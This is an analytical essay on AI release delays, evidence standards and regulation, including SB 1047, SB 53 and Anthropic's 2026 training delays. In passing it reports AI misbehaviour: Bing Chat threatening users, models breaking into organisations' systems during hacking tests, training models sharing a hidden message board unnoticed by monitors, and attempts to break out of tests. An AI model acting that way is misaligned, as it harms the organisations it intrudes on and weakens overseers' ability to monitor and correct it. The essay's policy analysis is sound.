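Waiting makes sense for harms that tests can reveal before release and for irreversible harms. It does little about slow-acting harms, because evidence of how a model affects its users can't be gathered until people use it. Most people in this dispute accept some waiting, but they disagree about who should have to prove what and about what companies and governments should do in the meantime.

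### Hard to foresee, then hard to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British inquiry into the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

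Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised preferring choices that people can reverse quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, some AI releases need much more caution than others. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, but took months to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently, partly because some users had become attached to it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the case for waiting is stronger before a company publishes a model's weights than before it updates an app.

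The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected while AI becomes more capable.

The report's first edition came out in January 2025. By that autumn, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The length of software task that the best models could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they responded by publishing a shorter "Key Update" between annual editions. This works well for test scores, which researchers can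 produce in days, but less well for harms, because publishing more often doesn't help if the studies aren't finished.

The update also reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could neither prove nor rule out that their latest models posed a serious risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. All three released the models with extra safeguards. This is a sensible compromise when a company knows which harm it fears and can design a filter for it, but it doesn't protect against harms that nobody has thought of.

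### When slow evidence suits the company

Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that waiting for evidence favours the companies whose products are under suspicion. They describe a feedback cycle in which underfunded outside researchers produce causal evidence too late for governments to act on, so companies have little reason to pay for more.

Orben and Matias propose a system of *minimum viable evidence*, in which researchers and governments would need less proof of harm before testing remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much proof is enough. According to the University of Cambridge, the amount required would fall further if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was not open about its own safety tests.

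The lower standard applies to testing a remedy, which is a much smaller step than imposing one on everybody. Researchers often have to show that a product causes harm before they can test a safer design. Orben and Matias want researchers to do both at once, partly because testing a remedy can also show whether the product caused the harm. Orben is now co-leading such a trial on social media. netwars' *In search of causality* (2026) reports that the trial will limit teenagers' use for six weeks and measure the effect. A chatbot company could remind a random half of its heaviest users to take breaks, then compare the two halves. Such a trial would miss any harm that persists after people cut back, so finding no effect would not show that the product is harmless.

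When a harm acts fast, even a short wait can allow a lot of damage. The same blog cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, or more than 200,000 a day. It was clear without a causal study where the images came from, so demanding more evidence would only have prolonged the abuse.

The lower standard for obstructive companies also has a good rationale, because a company would gain by withholding data if missing data always counted in its favour. But a company may have a legitimate reason to refuse a request, such as protecting its users' privacy. The rule would be fair only if the company knew in advance which requests it had to meet. For example, a request for weekly totals is much harder to refuse on privacy grounds than a request for users' conversations.

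### What false alarms cost

Asking for less proof produces faster answers but more mistakes. Suppose that researchers investigate 100 suspected harms, of which 20 are real. They use the usual 5% significance level and recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting each real harm. They would find 16 of the 20 and raise about two false alarms among the other 80. (Chance would produce about four misleading results, but half of those would suggest a benefit.)

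If the researchers raised the significance level to 20%, they could keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real harm with 43% fewer people, and finish sooner. But false alarms would rise from about two to eight, a third of all alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. Testing a break reminder unnecessarily eight times would do little harm, but eight unnecessary bans could do a lot. Nine of the ten signals from the US vaccine monitoring system were false alarms, but officials investigated before they changed any policy.

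Advice on whether to restrict a technology can depend on whether its safety or its harm has to be proven, as it did with social media. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three US organisations' reports on teenagers' mental health. The reports used similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources. The US Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that the platforms were safe enough for young people, and recommended limiting access. The National Academies found too little evidence that social media changes teenagers' health at the population level, and cautioned against broad restrictions. Both findings can be true, and the two bodies gave opposite advice largely because they required proof of different things.

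Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that a policy based on overstated evidence may fail, cause harm of its own and reduce trust in science. Remedies for AI problems can have side effects. An instruction to put accuracy first made models worse at giving justified reassurance, and the removal of GPT-4o left some users grieving. Those remedies addressed real faults, but a remedy for a harm that didn't exist could have the same side effects and no benefit.

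### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Some opponents objected that nobody had observed the disasters it was meant to prevent, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence. In a statement published by Stanford RegLab, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. A strict rule aimed at the wrong risk would use money and attention, and could be hard to repeal.

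Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Evidence is also biased towards harms that have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 28% per flight.

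Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the evidence in the two cases differs. By the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the evidence for some of the gravest AI risks was thin in 2024.

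According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 people who signed the Bommasani statement had ties to AI or data companies that the statement did not disclose. The signatories later added a general note that some of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known about these ties, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with their AI systems, for instance by banning a use. *Process regulation* governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures.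 In February 2025, the EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they compared that had a requirement for developers to monitor their systems after release and report on them.

Companies might object that this is a lot of paperwork, or that the information will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things. They add that if lawmakers go further because of the information, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended.

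The two camps are closer than they sound. The Bommasani statement also called for more transparency and better tools to monitor harms after release, neither of which is "highly committal". In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues went further, recommending that governments make companies disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers from legal action. California moved in the same direction when Newsom, a year after vetoing SB 1047, signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure and incident reports.

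A process rule can still fail to produce useful evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy. SB 53 doesn't count most slow-acting harms as incidents, so a company could obey it without learning whether its chatbot makes people dependent. A rule requiring companies to measure dependence among people who have used a chatbot for at least six months would do more to detect this harm, even if it didn't limit the product.

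### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason not to hold AI back. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, which is much slower than the pace at which laboratories improve it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. If AI follows a similar course, people will have time to notice problems and correct them, and governments should concentrate on making society resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust policy based on forecasts of disaster. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they say there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI.

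Adoption figures support the argument that slow adoption leaves time to find harms, but only for most firms. Four in five EU enterprises were not using AI in 2025, while ChatGPT, which people can use without a purchasing department's approval, had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its launch. Slow adoption by firms may protect their customers, but it doesn't protect a teenager who can install a chatbot in a minute. Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to check for harm, which took years with Epic's sepsis model.

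Some harms don't depend on adoption. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. No customer was involved, so slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented these break-ins. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing for harms that reach people through cautious organisations, and least convincing for harms from consumer apps and the developers' own experiments.

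### The price of holding useful systems back

Withholding a system can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. But this is a forecast by the head of a company that sells AI, and new treatments would still need trials and approval, which take time however good the models are. In the same essay, Amodei also argues that developers should slow down.

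The harm from delaying deployment can be measured more reliably for self-driving cars. If Waymo's rides replaced human driving, they had prevented around 55 crashes involving a serious injury or death by June 2026. If regulators had required statistical proof about deaths before allowing driverless rides, Waymo would have needed at least hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, so most of those crashes would probably have happened while it collected evidence.

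Waymo's deployment provides evidence about safety because its cars' crashes are visible, the company has to report them, and there is a human crash rate to compare them with. Where any of these conditions is missing, more use increases exposure to any harm without adding much knowledge of it, so Waymo's record does not support releasing AI systems in general before checking their safety.

How much a delay harms people also depends on what they can use instead. When a company holds back a new chatbot for six weeks, its customers keep using the previous one, which may be only two months old at the recent pace of releases. They miss only the new model's improvements during those weeks. That loss could matter to someone fighting a new kind of cyberattack, but it will be small for most users.

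### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He still wants to slow down, and the essay, published on 30 November, announces two delays at Anthropic.

The first concerns *pretraining*, the initial stage of building a model. Anthropic postponed this stage for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company said no incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic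 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

The second is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days.

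One measure postpones the start of training and the other restricts what Anthropic's own researchers do, so neither delays the public release of a finished model until there is evidence that it is safe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a third measure that comes closer, a pause on the general release of new frontier models, though Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

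The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. Two analyses used it to estimate what the delays would achieve.

| Delay | Analysis | Milestone | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six weeks before pretraining** | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| **14-day wait** | Lifland | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
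| | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| **60-day wait** | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| **60- to 90-day wait** | Lifland | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the six-week delay has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime, though the figure of two to three days is probably slightly too low. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period when AI is rapidly accelerating AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly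 worse. A wait can still delay a milestone by more than its own length because it recurs with every new model.

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and both analyses use the same model, so they are not independent. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer delay and has proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei's essay, by contrast, relies mainly on measures within the United States.

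Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that, by his account, they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. If so, a delay by one company gains very little time, which is a good argument for a rule that binds its competitors too.

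Outsiders can't easily check either delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. It also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone will judge whether its safety work is good enough to end the delay.

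### What such delays could reveal

The six-week delay before pretraining can reveal faults in the company's older models and in its security, but not in the next model, which doesn't exist yet. Once Anthropic searched its old test runs, it took a day to find the first three Claude break-ins. Six weeks would allow many such searches if someone decided to run them.

During the 14-day wait, safety staff can test the finished model. They could find fast-acting faults, such as flattery or attempts to break out of a test, if they look for them. They would often miss rare faults. If staff ran 10,000 test conversations a day and saw no serious harm in any of the 140,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 47,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a product with ten million conversations a day would cause more than 200 serious harms daily.

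A fault that rests on a mistaken assumption can last much longer than either delay. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, 110 to 140 days later, after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. Google may have known earlier, so this interval is only an upper limit on the detection latency. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training at OpenAI had what amounted to a shared message board for months before anyone noticed. Two more weeks of the same monitoring would probably not have revealed it.

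A delay of this kind cannot reveal a slow-acting harm to users, because the public does not use the model during the delay. If a company kept a model from everyone for 90 days, the first evidence of dependence would appear 90 days later. Even if the public were using the model, 90 days would be too short. The two teenagers whose parents sued chatbot companies had used the chatbots for about seven and ten months before they died.

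A staged release could reveal a delayed harm before most people are exposed, but if the harm took six months to appear, OpenAI would have about three newer models ready by the time the first results came in. It could release only every third model widely, which would deny most users the improvements in between. Or it could keep releasing at its present pace while small groups stayed on older versions, but then a warning about one model would come when most people were already using a later one.
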